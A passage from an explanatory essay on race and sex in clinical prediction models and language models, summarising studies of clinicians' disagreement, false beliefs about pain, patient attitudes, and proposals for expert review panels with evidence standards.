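The remedy is to give each group the predictions of the model that works best for it. For Black women, the model that used sex and race was wrong 55.5 percent of the time, and a model trained only on Black women reduced that by 33.1 percentage points. The true benefit may be smaller, because choosing the best of several models on a small group of patients tends to exaggerate the gain.

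Making this comparison for a language model would require training a second model on the notes after deleting the words that state the characteristic. Proxies such as "hysterectomy" would remain, so the comparison would measure only the benefit of stating the characteristic explicitly.

The test also relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. If doctors overlook heart disease in women, a model that is given each patient's sex can learn to predict fewer diagnoses for women. Its predictions will then match the records more closely, so it will pass the test. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that greater accuracy may not benefit a group when the recorded outcome is only a stand-in for the real one. Someone would need knowledge from outside the records to notice the problem.

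### Disagreement and false beliefs among clinicians

Clinicians have such knowledge, but they disagree about how to use it. Snipes, Sellers and colleagues (2011), in *Is race medically relevant?*, held ten focus groups with 40 Black and 50 White internists in five US cities. The physicians discussed a description of a 57-year-old woman who smoked and had diabetes and untreated high blood pressure, which did not give her race. Both Black and White physicians wanted to know her medical history, family history and weight. Most of the Black physicians said knowing her race would affect their treatment decisions, for example in choosing drugs or judging her risk of disease. Only four White physicians discussed race as important, while most said she needed aggressive treatment whatever her race.

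The discussions took place in 2005 and 2006, and people in a focus group influence one another, so the exact split may not apply today. But a hospital that recruited its panel from only one of these groups could have produced a different table.

Later surveys also found disagreement. In *Attitudes of Family Medicine Program Directors on Including Race in Clinical Presentations*, McLean, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed a 2021 survey of doctors who run US family medicine residency programs about whether the opening line of a case should give the patient's race, as in "a 40-year-old Black woman". Of the 260 who answered, 35.8 percent opposed the practice, 45.8 percent supported it in some circumstances and 18.5 percent supported it in all. Opposition was 46.2 percent among women and 26.5 percent among men, and it ranged from 16.2 percent in the South to 47.1 percent in the Northeast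 and Midwest.

Seven of the 11 Black directors opposed the practice. This need not conflict with the focus groups, since a doctor can consider race relevant to treatment and still not want it to shape a colleague's first impression. The answer matters for language models too, because hospital notes usually describe the patient in their opening words.

A single clinician can also hold conflicting views. *Medical educators' perceptions of race in clinical practice* (Futterman, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2020 survey of medical faculty at Georgetown University on why race mattered in clinical decisions. Of the 130 who explained, 63 mentioned disease risk, 45 mentioned treatment and 25 mentioned patients' experience of racism. Nineteen had said race had no biological basis, yet six of them gave reasons that implied biological differences, such as different responses to blood pressure drugs.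 Only about 7 percent of the faculty invited completed the survey, and the analysis left out anyone who thought race was unimportant, so the results cannot show how common these views are.

Medical organizations have not settled the matter either. In a 2023 survey described in *Efforts in Organized Medicine to Eliminate Harmful Race-Based Clinical Algorithms*, 15.6 percent of organizations had achieved their goals for eliminating tools that misuse race, 34.4 percent were working on it and 18.8 percent had not considered acting. According to *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, there is no consensus on whether or how risk models should include race.

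A more serious objection is that some clinicians believe things that are false. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, surveyed 222 White medical students and residents. The survey included 11 false statements about biological differences between Black and White people, such as that Black people's blood clots faster. About half of the participants rated at least one of them as possibly, probably or definitely true. Forty-two percent of second-year students and 25 percent of residents accepted the statement that Black people have thicker skin. The average participant accepted about 12 percent of the false statements. Firm belief was probably much rarer, because "possibly true" counted as acceptance.

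The participants also read two invented cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient. Those who held more false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's on a scale from 0 to 10, and recommended suitable treatment for the Black patient about 15 percentage points less often. Those with fewer false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and recommended suitable treatment equally often for both patients. The study cannot show that the beliefs caused the difference in treatment recommendations, and written cases may not reflect how students treat real patients.

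Clinicians might make a model worse at rating pain. The 2026 audit of 17 language models found no sign that the models rated Black patients' pain lower. A panel of clinicians who believed in a biological difference in pain could mark such a gap "keep" and ask developers to add it.

### Evidence standards, several raters and patients

A written standard would require raters to give reasons that others can check. For each row, clinicians could cite the study, its population and its date, and state whether the difference comes from biology, exposure, unequal care or unequal recording. A belief about skin thickness would not meet this standard because clinicians could not cite a study to support it.

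Medical advice changes, so the date of a medical judgment matters. One faculty member in the Georgetown survey wrote that colon cancer screening should start at 45 for African American patients and at 50 for White and Asian patients. Since 2021, the main US guideline has recommended starting at 45 for everyone at average risk.

Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, developed a written tool for assessing the risk of racial and ethnic bias in a prediction model as a whole. The keep-or-remove table would need a standard for judging individual patterns, including those that involve age and sex.

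Having several clinicians rate each pattern independently would show where they disagree. Using the majority rating improves accuracy only if their errors are mostly unrelated. Suppose five clinicians each have an 80 percent chance of marking a pattern correctly. If they err independently, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time. But if a shared false belief lowers each clinician's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only 32 percent of the time, less often than a single clinician.

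A diverse panel would help where members' experiences differ, as in the focus groups, but it would not remove every error they share. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found that both White and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain, so a panel of Black and White raters could still agree on that false assumption.

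Expert agreement often serves as the measure of correctness because nothing better is available. Hoffman and colleagues asked ten experienced physicians which treatments were suitable in their two pain cases. Nine would have prescribed a narcotic for the fracture and eight for the kidney stone, and international guidelines supported them. Their agreement is a reasonable standard for a study of students, but it does not show which treatment would have worked best. Similarly, high agreement on the table would show that clinicians could apply it consistently, but not that their judgments were correct.

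Patients can judge whether a use of their data is acceptable, which is separate from whether a pattern is medically accurate. Diao, Movva and colleagues surveyed 1,750 US adults in September 2024 for *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (2025). After weighting, 79.8 percent wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. However, 28.8 percent of Black and 30.4 percent of Hispanic respondents preferred to exclude race, compared with about 17 percent of Asian and White respondents.

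Respondents' comfort also depended on how doctors used race. Only 8.3 percent were uncomfortable if the doctor explained how and why race was involved, but 31.3 percent were if the doctor used it without asking. A hospital that runs a language model on notes containing the word "Black" is using race without asking unless it tells patients. Respondents were less comfortable with a social measure than with race, as in the survey Adibi and Sadatsafavi helped conduct. For a cancer risk calculator, 39.3 percent objected to income and 8.8 percent to race. Diao and colleagues caution that such preferences alone cannot justify including or excluding race.

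These surveys measured opinions about medicine, but no respondents reviewed a model's patterns, and van Aken and colleagues did not test their feedback loop. A hospital could test the loop by giving several panels a list that mixes well-established patterns with false ones planted by the researchers. Developers could then retrain the model according to each panel's marks and compare the resulting predictions with outcomes that do not depend on the judgment of the hospital's doctors, such as deaths in a public register or heart disease found by testing every patient.
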